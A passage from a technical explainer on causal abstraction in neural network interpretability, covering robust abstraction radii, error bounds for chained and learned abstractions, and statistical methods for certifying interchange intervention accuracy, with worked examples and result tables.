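A radius of 0.5 allows an average squared distance of 0.25, which is enough to move a quarter of the probability by one bit. At a radius of 1, all the probability can reach b = c = 0, and the error equals that of the worst single input. Increasing the radius therefore moves the score from a plain average over inputs towards the worst case. Felekis and colleagues describe a radius near 0 as approximating ordinary abstraction in one environment, and an unlimited radius as approximating uniform abstraction.

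The radius can be chosen large enough that the true environment provably falls within it with high probability, provided that extreme values are rare enough. The required radius shrinks as the sample grows, but slowly when there are many variables. For more than two variables, it is proportional to N^(−1/d), where N is the sample size and d is the number of variables in the larger model. With six variables, halving the radius takes 2^6 = 64 times as much data.

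The formula also contains constants that depend on the unknown true distribution. Felekis and colleagues set these constants by hand in their experiments, so the probability guarantee doesn't apply to the resulting radii.

They also prove an upper limit on the error for any given T. If m_i is the total mismatch on the observed data under intervention i, the worst-case error is at most the average over interventions of

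( m_i + r_H + r_L ‖T‖ )²

Here r_H and r_L are the radii for the simple and detailed models, each multiplied by √N, and ‖T‖ is the largest factor by which T can stretch a vector. For example, if m_i is 3 for every intervention, r_H and r_L are both 1, and ‖T‖ is 2, then the squared error is 9 on the observed data and at most (3 + 1 + 2)² = 36 in the worst case. The guarantee is weaker when the translation T magnifies small changes in the detailed model. Because the bound is proved, it covers shifts that no test has sampled, but only those within the radii.

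### Results with different radii

Felekis and colleagues tested the method on five pairs of models. In one pair, a smoking model loses its tar variable when simplified. Two pairs come from a lung cancer simulation, one linear and one nonlinear. The others use data from battery manufacturing and images of coloured digits. The researchers measured the error on clean test data and again after adding random noise to all of it. The table compares a radius of 0, the radius from the formula, and a larger or smaller radius that did well on the noisy data. The units differ between model pairs, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

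| Models | Test data | Radius 0 | Radius from the formula | Tuned radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoking | clean | 1.25 | 2.67 | 1.74 |
| Smoking | noisy | 6.74 | 11.28 | 2.37 |
| Lung cancer, linear | clean | 5.45 | 5.86 | 6.81 |
| Lung cancer, linear | noisy | 64.7 | 61.9 | 23.0 |
| Lung cancer, nonlinear | clean | 16.4 | 16.0 | 9.0 |
| Lung cancer, nonlinear | noisy | 877 | 808 | 122 |
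| Batteries | clean | 93.5 | 84.0 | 77.8 |
| Batteries | noisy | 320 | 297 | 268 |
| Coloured digits | clean | 87.6 | 69.8 | 20.1 |
| Coloured digits | noisy | 22,207 | 215 | 48.2 |

A tuned radius lowered the error on noisy data for all five pairs, and for the digits it did so by a factor of more than 400. The battery result is weak evidence, because the standard deviations on noisy data were around 150. In the two linear simulations, the tuned radius did slightly worse than a radius of 0 on clean data, as expected when the radius allows for shifts that don't happen.

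In the nonlinear simulation, the tuned radius did better than a radius of 0 even on clean data, which Felekis and colleagues attribute to overfitting. When they reused the noise samples from training, the error was 2.4 with a radius of 0 and 13.5 with the tuned radius, but on new samples the errors were 16.4 and 9.0, respectively.

The radius from the formula was much less reliable. For the smoking models it was 0.11, which gave a higher error than no robustness at all, on both clean and noisy data. Oddly, 0.11 did worse on these models than either 0 or 2, which suggests that the size of the set of environments wasn't all that affected the results. The optimization may have affected them too. The results above for the smoking and linear lung cancer models assume normally distributed noise. Without that assumption, the formula's radius more than doubled the error on noisy data for the linear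 lung cancer models, from 1,291 to 2,928.

The tuned radii are also hard to use as a guide, because Felekis and colleagues selected the best-performing radius in each setting, and someone who doesn't know what shift is coming can't do that. The method trains against the worst environment, but the experiments report average errors under particular kinds of noise, so they don't measure how close the error comes to its guaranteed limit.

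The method requires the causal graph of each model, or a good estimate of it, and a specification of which interventions correspond. For a neural network, the graph is known, but which interventions correspond is part of the hypothesis being tested. None of the five experiments tested an explanation of a trained network's internal steps.

The guarantee also covers only the average over interventions. The linear lung cancer simulation has 21 interventions, counting the case with no intervention, so with equal weights each makes up less than 5% of the average. A translation could do badly on one intervention in every environment and still have a low error. The general definition allows a maximum over interventions as well, but Felekis and colleagues chose the mean to keep the computation practical.

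## Bounding the error when abstractions are chained or learned

Researchers might go from a large network to a short algorithm in several steps, first replacing the network with a smaller one that behaves almost the same, then explaining the smaller one, and then simplifying the explanation. Each step adds some error, and testing the final explanation against the original network may be impractical, so it is useful to know when small errors at every step guarantee a small error at the end. This depends largely on how much the translation between levels stretches distances, which ‖T‖ measures in the bound of Felekis and colleagues.

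### Simplifying before or after translating

Beckers and colleagues describe the ideal gas law as the result of two steps. We first pretend that gas particles collide elastically and without friction, which is an approximation. We then replace the particles' kinetic energy with temperature, which is an abstraction. The steps can also come in the opposite order, and the order affects the guarantee.

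Suppose that we translate first. H* is an exact abstraction of the network L, and H is a simpler algorithm with the same variables as H*, whose predictions are always within α of those of H*. Then H is also within α of the network. To prove this, take any input u and allowed intervention i. Because H* is exact,

τ( L(u, i) ) = H*( δ(u), ω(i) )

The state that H predicts is within α of the right-hand side, so it is also within α of the left-hand side. For example, the toy algorithm exactly abstracts the toy network if N1 and N2 together stand for P. If a rougher algorithm outputs 0.95 instead of the toy algorithm's 1, and 0.05 instead of its 0, then its output is always within 0.05 of the network's.

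Now suppose that we simplify first. L* is a simplified network whose states are always within α of those of L, and H is an exact abstraction of L*. Here α is a distance between network states, while the error of H is a distance between algorithm states, and the translation can make the second distance larger or smaller than the first. Let

k = max over u and i of d_H( τ(L(u, i)), τ(L*(u, i)) ) / d_L( L(u, i), L*(u, i) )

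where d_L and d_H are the distances at the two levels, and we skip tests on which L and L* reach the same state. The error of H is then at most kα. The proof is again short. On every test, the states of L and L* differ by at most α, so their translations differ by at most kα, and the translated state of L* is exactly what H predicts.

For example, suppose L and L* differ by a total Euclidean distance of 0.1 across 100 network variables. If a high-level variable is the sum of the 100, it can be off by √100 × 0.1 = 1, so k can be as high as 10. This happens if every variable is off by 0.01 in the same direction. If the high-level variable is the average, it can be off by at most 0.01, and k is at most 0.1. If half the errors are positive and half are negative, they can cancel completely. The sum also has 100 times the range of the average, so an error of 1 in the sum is no more serious than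 an error of 0.01 in the average, and k means little without the scale of the high-level variable.

Many translations turn an activation into 0 or 1 by comparing it with a threshold. This keeps k small only if activations stay well away from the threshold. Let L* be the toy network, whose activations are exactly 0 or 1, and let L be a trained version whose activations are not exactly 0 or 1. We translate with a threshold of 0.5 and set the distance between two translated states to 1 if they differ. A translated value can change only if some activation moves by at least 0.5, so k is at most 2, and if α is below 0.5 the error is 0. But if L* sometimes had an activation of 0.501, a change of 0.002 could flip the translated value, and k could reach 500.

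Computing k exactly requires running every test on both L and L*, and anyone who does that can measure the error of H directly. An upper limit derived from the translation alone, such as 10 for a sum of 100 variables, is more useful because it holds for any pair of networks.

### Splitting an approximate abstraction in two

Beckers and colleagues show that the reverse doesn't always hold, because H can be an approximate abstraction of L even when no intermediate model makes one of the two steps exact.

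In one of their examples, the network is a chain of three variables. X1 copies the input bit, X2 copies X1, and X3 copies X2. The algorithm has a variable Y1 that stands for the pair (X1, X3) and a variable Y2 that stands for X2. Here is what the network does when the input is 0:

| Intervention on the network | (X1, X2, X3) | Y1 | Y2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X1←1 and X3←0 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
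| X1←0 and X3←1 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| X2←0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| X2←1 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

In the top two rows, setting Y1 to different values changes Y2, so an exact algorithm would need a rule that makes Y2 depend on Y1. In the bottom two rows, setting Y2 changes Y1, so Y1 would also have to depend on Y2. A model without loops can't have both rules, so no exact H* exists for these variables, and we can't describe the approximate algorithm as a simplification of an exact one.

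Grouping a variable before X2 with one after it causes the problem. A researcher could easily do the same in a trained network by assigning units from layers 1 and 3 to one high-level variable and units from layer 2 to another.

The opposite order does work here. Beckers and colleagues prove that if each high-level variable has its own separate group of network variables (the constructive case), there is always an L* with the same variables as L that H abstracts exactly. We can construct L* in time polynomial in the number of interventions times the number of inputs. For each input and intervention, we run H and give each group activations that translate into the value H computes for its variable. Network variables outside these groups get a fixed value, and intervening on them affects nothing else.

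This theorem is weaker than it sounds. For the original toy claim, in which N1 alone plays the role of P, the construction gives

- N1 = a AND b
- N2 = 0
- N3 = c
- O = N1 OR N3

L* is just the algorithm rewritten in the network's variables. Its construction doesn't depend on how L works or on the size of the error, so it produces an L* whether the algorithm is nearly right or badly wrong. The theorem also sets no upper limit on the distance between L* and L. The bound kα gives only a minimum distance of e/k, where e is the error of H.

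Without separate groups, both orders can fail. In another of their examples, the network has three variables A, B and C, all 0 unless set, and the algorithm has D = A XOR B and E = B XOR C. (XOR is 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1.) Setting only A, or only B, leaves every combination of D and E possible, so it translates into no intervention. But A←1 leads to (D, E) = (1, 0), and B←1 leads to (1, 1), so an exact H* would have to give both results, as well as (0, 0), without any intervention. The given algorithm always has D = E = 0, so for it to be exact, A, B and C would always have to be equal in L*. Setting either A or B would then have to change the other, which is another loop.

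### When errors add up along a chain

For interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tests that a chain fails is at most the sum of the shares that its steps fail. The toy claim fails on 8 of the 64 swaps of P. Suppose someone simplifies the algorithm further by dropping C, so that Y = P. The simpler algorithm's output differs from H's when c is 1 in the base and a AND b is 0 in the source, which happens in 24 of the 64 swaps. The network's output can differ from the simpler algorithm's only where at least one of these two mismatches occurs, so on at most 8 + 24 = 32 swaps. Here it differs on all 32, because the 8 need c = 0 in the base and the 24 need c = 1, so no swap is in both groups. Scores of 87.5% and 62.5% on the same swaps therefore guarantee a score of at least 50% for the whole chain, which is the exact score here.

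KL divergence offers no such guarantee, as Rischel and Weichwald show with a model M of two air conditioners. Each has 100 settings, and the room temperature runs from 1 to 100. With both at setting 100, the probability of temperature n is proportional to 1/n². With only the first at 100, it is proportional to 1/n³. Otherwise it is proportional to 1/100ⁿ, so the temperature is nearly always 1. A simpler model M′ ignores the second air conditioner, and M″ ignores both. If someone sets both to 100, the errors (with natural logarithms) are:

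| | KL divergence | Jensen-Shannon distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M to M′ | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| M′ to M″ | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Sum of the two steps | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| M to M″ directly | 1.52 | 0.37 |

M gives a 39% chance of a temperature above 1, while M″ gives about 1%. (They print 0.01%, but their formulas give 1.2%.)

KL divergence weights each outcome by its probability under the more detailed model. M″ gives temperatures of 4 or more about a hundredth of the probability that M′ gives them. Such temperatures have a probability of only 3.5% under M′, so this mistake has a limited effect on the error from M′ to M″. It has a much larger effect when M is compared directly with M″, because their probability under M is 17%. Rischel and Weichwald prove that both steps can have a KL divergence below any chosen positive number while the direct comparison exceeds any other chosen number.

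Jensen-Shannon distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the direct distance can't exceed the sum of the distances through M′. Its square, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, does not obey the inequality. For example, if two steps each have a divergence of 0.04, each distance is 0.2, so the direct distance is at most 0.4. The corresponding limit on the direct divergence is 0.16, twice the 0.08 obtained by adding the two divergences.

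The triangle inequality isn't enough by itself when the models have different variables. Take one intervention on M″, and consider three predictions in the vocabulary of M″:

- P comes from M″ itself.
- Q comes from M′, translated up one level.
- R comes from M, translated up two levels.

The triangle inequality gives d(P, R) ≤ d(P, Q) + d(Q, R). The distance d(P, Q) is at most the error from M′ to M″. The error from M to M′ is measured in the vocabulary of M′, but Q and R are the predictions after translation into the vocabulary of M″. To bound d(Q, R) by that error, we need to know that translating the predictions doesn't increase the distance between them. It can't increase the Jensen-Shannon distance, because in the guessing game described earlier, a player who sees only a translated outcome never has more information than one who sees the original. The total error is therefore at most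 the sum of the two errors.

The Wasserstein distance can fail this second requirement. Rischel and Weichwald give the example of two points that are 1 apart at one level and 2 apart at the next, so the translation doubles distances. They note that the total error is still at most the sum of the steps' errors if no translation stretches distances, that is, if k ≤ 1. With a larger stretch factor, later translations can magnify earlier errors. Three steps with an error of 0.1 each give a total of at most 0.3 if k is 1. If k is 10, the limit is 10 + 1 + 0.1 = 11.1, and the step closest to the network contributes 10 of that.

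They also apply the idea to models of the real world. If M is within 0.1 of reality and M′ is within 0.2 of M, then M′ should be within 0.3 of reality, and no new experiments are needed to conclude this. The argument is informal because nobody has a complete mathematical description of reality. We have one for a neural network, so the network itself can be the starting point.

### An objection about random models

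Méloux and colleagues object that, because of how Zennaro and colleagues treat randomness, composing two valid abstractions may produce an invalid one. They state this in one sentence and give no counterexample. The appendix they cite instead proves that errors in their own measure, the causal abstraction error, add up when abstractions are composed.

This does not conflict with Rischel and Weichwald's result, which concerns a different measure. The problem may come from the even split that Zennaro and colleagues use to translate downward. It can't come from Jensen-Shannon distance, since both measures use it. Suppose that 20% of light smokers, 60% of heavy smokers and 60% of very heavy smokers are ill. We first merge the heavy and very heavy smokers into one group, 60% of whom are ill. We then merge this group with the light smokers, and an even split gives an illness rate of 40% for all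 smokers. Each step has an ISIL error of 0. If we go straight from three groups to one, however, the even split gives each group a third of the weight, and the illness rate is 46.7%. The ISIL error of the whole chain is therefore 0.048.

Rischel and Weichwald avoid this because the chain's weights come from those the modeller chose for each step. In this example, the chain would give light smokers a weight of 1/2 and the other two groups 1/4 each, and the error would be 0. The objection also applies to not every one of the four measures of Zennaro and colleagues. IC uses only upward translations, and in diagrams like this one its errors add up by the argument given above for P, Q and R.

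The proof by Méloux and colleagues uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Because they average over interventions rather than taking the maximum, they also have to assume that the weights on the interventions fit together from level to level. Suppose M′ is completely wrong about 1% of interventions and right about the rest, so that its average error is 0.01. If every intervention on M″ uses that 1%, the whole chain's error can be 1. The toy chain met the assumption because both steps used the same 64 swaps.

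They also give a bound for KL divergence. If the predictions of M and M′ never differ by more than a fixed factor, the total error is at most the sum of the two errors plus a term that depends on the square root of the error from M′ to M″. When that error is small, its square root is much larger. For example, if the factor is e (about 2.7) and the error is 0.01, the extra term can be as large as √0.02, or about 0.14.

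### Bounding the error of a learned abstraction

Everything so far assumes that someone has proposed a high-level model. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, learn one from measurements of the low-level system. They look for a small number of factors that summarize how the low-level variables affect each other, and use these factors as the variables of the high-level model. Learned functions compute each factor from some of the low-level variables and then predict other low-level variables from the factors.

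Training maximizes a score S, the average log-probability that the learned model gives to the variables nobody intervened on. The abstraction error Δ is the average squared distance between the factors we get by running the network and translating, and those we get by running the learned high-level model. Their theorem 4 says that

Δ ≤ 2σ² × K × ( −S − C )

Here σ² is the largest noise variance in the learned model, C is a constant that depends on the noise variances, and K depends on the graph and on how much the learned functions can stretch distances. A better training score therefore lowers the upper bound on the abstraction error if K and the noise variances stay the same.

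The proof follows errors from factor to factor. In the simplest case, each factor depends on one variable, which depends on one earlier factor, and

e_new ≤ 2L² ( r + ℓ² e_old )

The parts are:

- e_old and e_new are the squared errors of the earlier factor and the later one.
- r is the squared error in predicting the variable between them.
- ℓ is the largest factor by which the function from factor to variable stretches distances, and L is the same for the function from variable to factor.

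The factor of 2 is needed because squared distance doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. For example, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

Suppose r is 0.01 everywhere. If L and ℓ are both 1, the limits for the first three factors in a chain are 0.02, 0.06 and 0.14, and the limit for the tenth is 20.46. If L and ℓ are both 2, the first three limits are 0.08, 2.64 and 84.56. The bound is linear in the training loss, but it can grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

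The theorem requires L and ℓ to be finite. Ordinary neural networks usually meet this condition, though the values may be too large for the bound to be useful. The learned model must also have normally distributed noise. The proof uses this assumption only to turn the score into a squared error, so real activations don't need to be normally distributed. Finally, the factors must not form a loop. For layered networks, Saulus and colleagues ensure this by making each factor take input only from layers before the ones it predicts.

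In a real network, the inputs are a more likely source of trouble. The theorem assumes that the network and the high-level model share a context, and the rules in the proof can use that context, but the predictor in the training score receives only the factors. First-layer activations vary with the network's input, and no earlier factor can predict this variation. It therefore counts as prediction error and can keep the bound well above 0 even when the factors are right.

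The choice of interventions may matter even more in practice. Δ is an average over the interventions in the training distribution, so training the model only on ordinary activations gives a bound only for ordinary runs, not for later attempts to steer the network with large edits. Even for the training distribution, the theorem concerns the true average, which experimenters must estimate from a sample.

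The size of Δ is also partly arbitrary. Saulus and colleagues prove that we can relabel a factor's values in any reversible way without changing what the model implies about the network. For example, if we divide every factor by 100 and multiply it by 100 again in the next function, all predictions stay the same, but Δ becomes 10,000 times smaller. So a low Δ means little unless we compare it with how much the factors vary.

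Saulus and colleagues tried the method on five small networks trained to recognize multiples of 6, each with three hidden layers of 32 units. The natural algorithm checks divisibility by 2 and by 3. They learned three factors from the 96 activations and measured how strongly the factors depended on these concepts, using a score from 0 to 1 that also detects nonlinear relationships. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.07 for irrelevant concepts such as divisibility by 7. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2, but the dependence score for divisibility by 3 was only 0.32. The results show that the factors carry relevant information, but the scores don't measure Δ. The researchers leave testing whether changing the factors reliably changes what a network does to future work.

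## Estimating the score from a finite number of tests

The toy claim has only 64 swaps of P, so we can run them all and know that its score is exactly 87.5%. Nobody can run every test on a language model, so experimenters run a few hundred or a few thousand and report the share that agree. That share is only an estimate of the score from running every test. With 100 randomly chosen swaps, the estimate for the toy claim is typically off by about 3 percentage points, which is half the gap between the claim's score and its do-nothing baseline of 81.25%.

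Asiaee treats this as an ordinary problem in statistics. The framework, called Certified Interventional Fidelity, starts by writing down the quantity that the experiment is supposed to estimate:

θ = the mean of Y(X, I), with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

D is the distribution of inputs, Π is the distribution of interventions, and Y is the score of a single test, which must lie between 0 and 1. For the toy claim, Y is 1 if the two outputs differ and 0 if they match, so θ is 1/8 and the IIA is 1 − θ. Any range of uncertainty applies only to the mean of Y under that D and Π.

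If we fix the number of tests n in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a range that contains θ with probability at least 1 − δ:

estimate ± √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, so a range of ±0.05 takes ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²), or 738 tests. A range of ±0.025 takes four times as many. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs. But it has to hold for any scores between 0 and 1, including the most variable case, where half the tests fail. For the toy claim, the usual normal approximation gives ±0.05 after only 169 tests. Asiaee accepts such approximations if n is large and the experimenter commits to it beforehand.

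The formula also requires the tests to be independent. We can make 10,000 pairs of base and source from 100 prompts, but they aren't 10,000 independent tests of how well the explanation does on prompts in general. If c happens to be 1 in most of the 100 prompts, most of the 10,000 swaps will agree for that reason alone.

### Checking early

In practice, people look at the results as they come in and use them to decide whether to continue. Suppose someone hopes to report a score of at least 95% for the toy claim and checks after every test from the tenth onward. The first ten swaps all agree with probability 0.875^10, or 26%, in which case this person can stop at the first check.

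Reporting a Hoeffding interval doesn't solve the problem. Each interval can miss the true value with probability up to 5%, and an experimenter who checks ten times has ten chances to stop on a miss. Because the checks share most of their data, the chance of at least one miss is lower than it would be for ten separate experiments, but it can still exceed 5%. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated repeated checking in surveys with no real effect, testing for one after every 10 respondents from 100 up to 2,500, for a total of 241 checks. The false positive rate rose far above the nominal 5% with conventional p-values but stayed below 5% with a method designed for repeated checking.

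These methods produce a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each n. With probability at least 95%, all of them contain the true value. An experimenter can therefore stop testing at any time and for any reason, including that the result looks good.

The simplest construction divides the 5% among all possible stopping points. The interval after n tests gets an error probability of

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

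This gives 3.04% to the first interval, 0.76% to the second, 0.34% to the third, and so on, for a total of exactly 5%. The chance that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of their separate chances of missing, so it is at most 5%.

This freedom widens the range. After 738 tests, it is ±0.109 instead of ±0.05, and narrowing it to ±0.05 takes 4,172 tests. Much of the widening comes from the crude way of dividing the 5%. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) gives a more careful construction, whose intervals stay less than twice as wide as ordinary ones over a huge range of sample sizes.

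### Betting against each possible score

We can reduce the number of tests even more by using the fact that good explanations produce scores that hardly vary. In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) turn the problem into a set of gambling games, one for each possible value m of the mean. In each game, the player starts with one unit of money and bets on the tests one at a time, at odds that would be fair if the mean were m. A player who makes a lot of money in the game for m has good evidence that the mean isn't m.

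After a test with score B, the player's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(B − m)

The player chooses λ before seeing the score. A negative λ is a bet that the score will be below m. Suppose B is 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement, and we want to rule out a disagreement rate of 10%, so m = 0.1. With λ = −0.5, each agreement multiplies the player's money by 1.05 and each disagreement multiplies it by 0.55. If the true rate were 10%, the average multiplier would be 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the player would expect to gain nothing.

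By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20 in a game with no expected gain is at most 1/20. So once the money in the game for m reaches 20, we can exclude m with 95% confidence. Checking repeatedly is safe because the bound covers all times at once. The interval at any time consists of all the values of m for which the money has never reached 20 or, in the simpler version that Asiaee uses, is currently below 20.

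If every test agrees and every bet is as large as allowed, the money against m = 0.1 reaches 20 after 62 tests, because 1.05^62 is just over 20. Asiaee's rule starts λ at 0, adjusts it after each test, and keeps it between −0.5 and 0.5. The first three bets are therefore smaller than the limit, so an unbroken run of agreements takes 64 tests to reach 20. After that run, one disagreement cancels the gain from about 12 agreements.

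By comparison, an experimenter who fixes the number of tests in advance needs only 29 agreements in a row, since 0.9^29 is below 0.05. The other 35 of the 64 are needed because the experimenter can look at the results at any time and because λ is limited.

### How many tests it took

Asiaee tried both kinds of confidence sequence on the smaller MNIST networks described earlier. The experiment stopped when the lower end of the interval passed a score of 0.90. The swap probability was 0.1, because at 0.5 none of these networks came near that score.

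| How the smaller network was made | Units kept | Estimated score | Tests with betting | Tests with Hoeffding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing removed | 512 | 1.000 | 64 | 889 |
| Removing the units that vary least | 256 | 0.990 | 64 | 1,141 |
| Merging units | 256 | 0.984 | 93 | 1,219 |
| Merging units | 128 | 0.956 | 131 | 3,393 |
| Removing units at random | 256 | 0.954 | 249 | 3,549 |
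| Merging units | 64 | 0.929 | 1,813 | over 10,000 |
| Removing the units that vary least | 128 | 0.917 | 4,725 | over 10,000 |

(Asiaee counts each test as one forward pass, although a swap also needs a run on the source.)

The top row compares the original network with itself, so it shows that the Hoeffding sequence would need 889 tests even for a perfect explanation. The second row's 64 is the lowest number the betting rule allows, so all of the first 64 tests must have agreed. A network that fails 1% of the time passes 64 tests in a row about half the time, and the same network could easily have needed 80 or 90 tests with slightly worse luck. The rows for 0.956 and 0.954 also suggest how much chance matters, since their scores are almost equal but one took nearly twice as many tests with betting.

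The number of tests needed depends mostly on the distance between the score and the threshold. With betting, it takes 64 tests to show that a score of 0.990 is above 0.90, and 4,725 to show the same for a score of 0.917. An experimenter who sets the threshold just below the expected score should plan for thousands of tests.

The other experiment used GPT-2 small and sentences like the earlier one about John, Mary and the milk. A circuit is a subset of a network's components thought to do a particular job. Here the components were attention heads, which move information between words. The experimenter runs the network on a corrupted prompt, restores the circuit's activations from the clean prompt, and measures how much of the original gap between the two names' logits is recovered. The score runs from 0 for no recovery to 1 for full recovery, and values outside that range are clipped to 0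 or 1.

A circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2% on average. Certifying a recovery of at least 90% took 102 tests with betting and 1,875 with Hoeffding. Certifying 95% took 357 tests with betting and more than the budget of 2,000 with Hoeffding. But a circuit of 3 heads recovered 96.4% and needed 110 tests to pass 90%, so passing that threshold is weak evidence that all 13 heads belong in the explanation. These tests also involve no high-level algorithm, so they measure whether restoring certain heads restores the behaviour, but not what the heads compute.

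Asiaee tested the guarantee by running 500 simulated evaluations in each of several settings and counting how often the interval contained the true value. In Asiaee's summary, this fraction ranges from 0.930 to 1.000 for the betting intervals. The 0.930 comes from intervals with a 90% guarantee, so it does not violate the 95% guarantee.

| Promised | Betting, plain sampling | Betting, repeated checking | Hoeffding, both |
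| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| 95% | 0.998 | 0.966 | 1.000 |
| 90% | 0.996 | 0.930 | 1.000 |

In the column for repeated checking, the experimenter checked the interval after every 10 tests and stopped as soon as it excluded a value chosen in advance. The betting intervals contained the true score more often than the guaranteed rate, but only by a small margin. The Hoeffding intervals always contained it, which is another sign that they are wider than necessary. All these runs used one smaller network, so the theorem is still the main reason to trust the method on other networks.

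None of this protects against testing the wrong thing. For the misleading claim about U and V in the modified toy network, the lower end of a betting interval would quickly rise to just below 100%, and the interval would be correct because the claim's IIA is 100%. Asiaee also distinguishes estimating a quantity reliably from choosing one that captures the causal structure.

### The cost of rare errors

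Someone who suspects that an explanation is wrong may only want to find one counterexample. If it fails on a fraction p of tests, the chance that n independent tests all miss the failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, we need

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which is about 3/p when p is small. For the toy claim, p is 0.125 and the answer is 23 tests. If c is 0 in only a tenth of the bases, p falls to 0.025 and the answer is 119. For an error on one test in 1,000, it is 2,995. The same calculation works in reverse: if 738 tests turn up no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.4%.

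Méloux and colleagues tested whether this relationship holds as networks grow. They used Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer that implements it, so the algorithm the network computes is known. Their program computes each token's rank, the number of other tokens in the sequence that are smaller. They compiled it for nine sequence lengths from 2 to 15.

The wrong explanation failed only when the first token was the smallest, giving it the highest rank instead of rank 0. In a random sequence of ℓ distinct tokens, the first is the smallest with probability 1/ℓ, so the error is rarer in longer sequences. The number of tests needed for a 95% chance of detecting the error grew roughly in proportion to ℓ for all four versions of the error measure they tried. They conclude that the number of tests needed depends on how rarely the error occurs, not on the transformer's depth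 or width.

They put the number at about 2.5ℓ and credit an analytic calculation, but they don't print it. Setting p = 1/ℓ in the formula above gives slightly more:

| Length ℓ | Chance of the error | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it | Tests divided by ℓ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1/2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 14 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 29 | 2.9 |
| 15 | 1/15 | 44 | 2.9 |

So the exact multiplier of ℓ is 2.5 for the shortest sequences and approaches 3 for long ones. Using 2.5ℓ at length 15 would give a detection rate of about 93%, which is a small difference in practice.

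I think a more serious limit on the 1/p rule is that it assumes the right explanation never fails. This is true of a compiled transformer, where a single disagreement proves that the explanation is wrong. In a trained network, even a good explanation fails on some swaps. Suppose the best available explanation fails on 10% of tests, and a rival has an additional mistake that raises this to 11%. A single failure is then almost no evidence of the additional mistake. To detect the extra 1% with 95% probability and a 5% chance of a false alarm, we would need about 10,000 tests. If the additional mistake were the only source of failures, 299 would be enough. When other failures are common, the number of tests needed grows with 1/p² rather than 1/p.

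### Steering tests toward failures

An experimenter can find rare errors faster by testing more often where they seem likely. In the toy claim with c = 0 in a tenth of the bases, an experimenter who suspects that failures occur only when c = 0 could draw half the tests in the usual way and the other half only from bases with c = 0. Then 55% of all tests have c = 0, the failure rate rises from 2.5% to 13.75%, and the experimenter needs 21 tests instead of 119 for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

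A plain average of these tests would give the claim a score of 86.25% instead of the correct 97.5%. To fix this, we multiply each test's error by an importance weight, which is the test's probability under the target distribution Π divided by its probability under the distribution we sampled from. Here a test with c = 0 gets a weight of 0.1/0.55, so the average weighted error is 0.1375 × 0.1/0.55 = 0.025, which gives the correct score of 97.5%.

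Asiaee lets the experimenter change the steering during the experiment, as long as they decide how to draw each test before seeing its score. A fixed share of the tests must still come from Π. If the experimenter steers a share α of the tests, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), so no single test can dominate the estimate.

Steering can make it slower to confirm a good score, because the method has to allow for a failure with the maximum weight, which is 1.43 when α = 0.3. The betting method divides every weighted score by 1.43 to keep it between 0 and 1, so the candidate value of 10% becomes 7%. Each agreement then multiplies the money by at most 1.035 instead of 1.05, and even an explanation that never fails needs at least 88 tests. In Asiaee's experiments, the smaller network needed 64 tests with plain sampling and 131 with steering.

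A second comparison ran each sampling method five times. Fixed steering favoured units with large outgoing weights, and adaptive steering favoured units whose swaps had failed before. The figures are the median number of tests needed.

| Task | Plain sampling | Fixed steering | Adaptive steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show that a score of about 0.55 is below 0.70 | 88 | 201 | 118 |
| Show that a score of about 0.92 is at least 0.90 | 1,217 | 1,708 | 3,800 |

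Asiaee concludes that adaptive steering is more useful for finding failures than for certifying good scores. The evidence that it helps find failures is thin. Adaptive steering beat plain sampling in three of the five runs, but its median number of tests was higher. It also updated only after every 100 tests, so in a run that stopped at 118, only the last 18 tests could benefit. Almost half the tests failed anyway, which left little to gain from steering. Steering should help most when failures are rare, as in the toy example, but they weren't rare in either task.

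### Comparing explanations and picking the best

Two explanations may have overlapping intervals even though one is clearly better. Running both on the same tests and estimating the average difference makes the comparison more precise. Suppose explanation A fails on 8 of the 64 toy swaps, and explanation B fails on the same 8 and 2 others. The 8 shared failures cause most of the noise in each estimate when the explanations are tested on separate random samples, but they cancel when both are tested on the same swaps. The difference is then 0 on 62 of the 64 swaps, and its variance is about an eighth of what it would be with separate samples.

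Only a method that responds to variance can benefit from this. When Asiaee compared two of the smaller networks with 256 units at a swap probability of 0.5, merging units gave a disagreement rate 3.3 percentage points lower than removing units at random. The Hoeffding range of ±6.7 points was too wide to show which method is better, but the betting range of ±1.6 points was narrow enough to favour merging.

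Testing many candidates and reporting only the highest-scoring one creates a different problem. Suppose 100 units have no effect on the toy network's output, so each has a true score of 81.25%, and we test each on its own random sample of 64 swaps. The chance that at least one scores 92% or more is 72%, and anyone who saw only that unit's result would think it better than N1.

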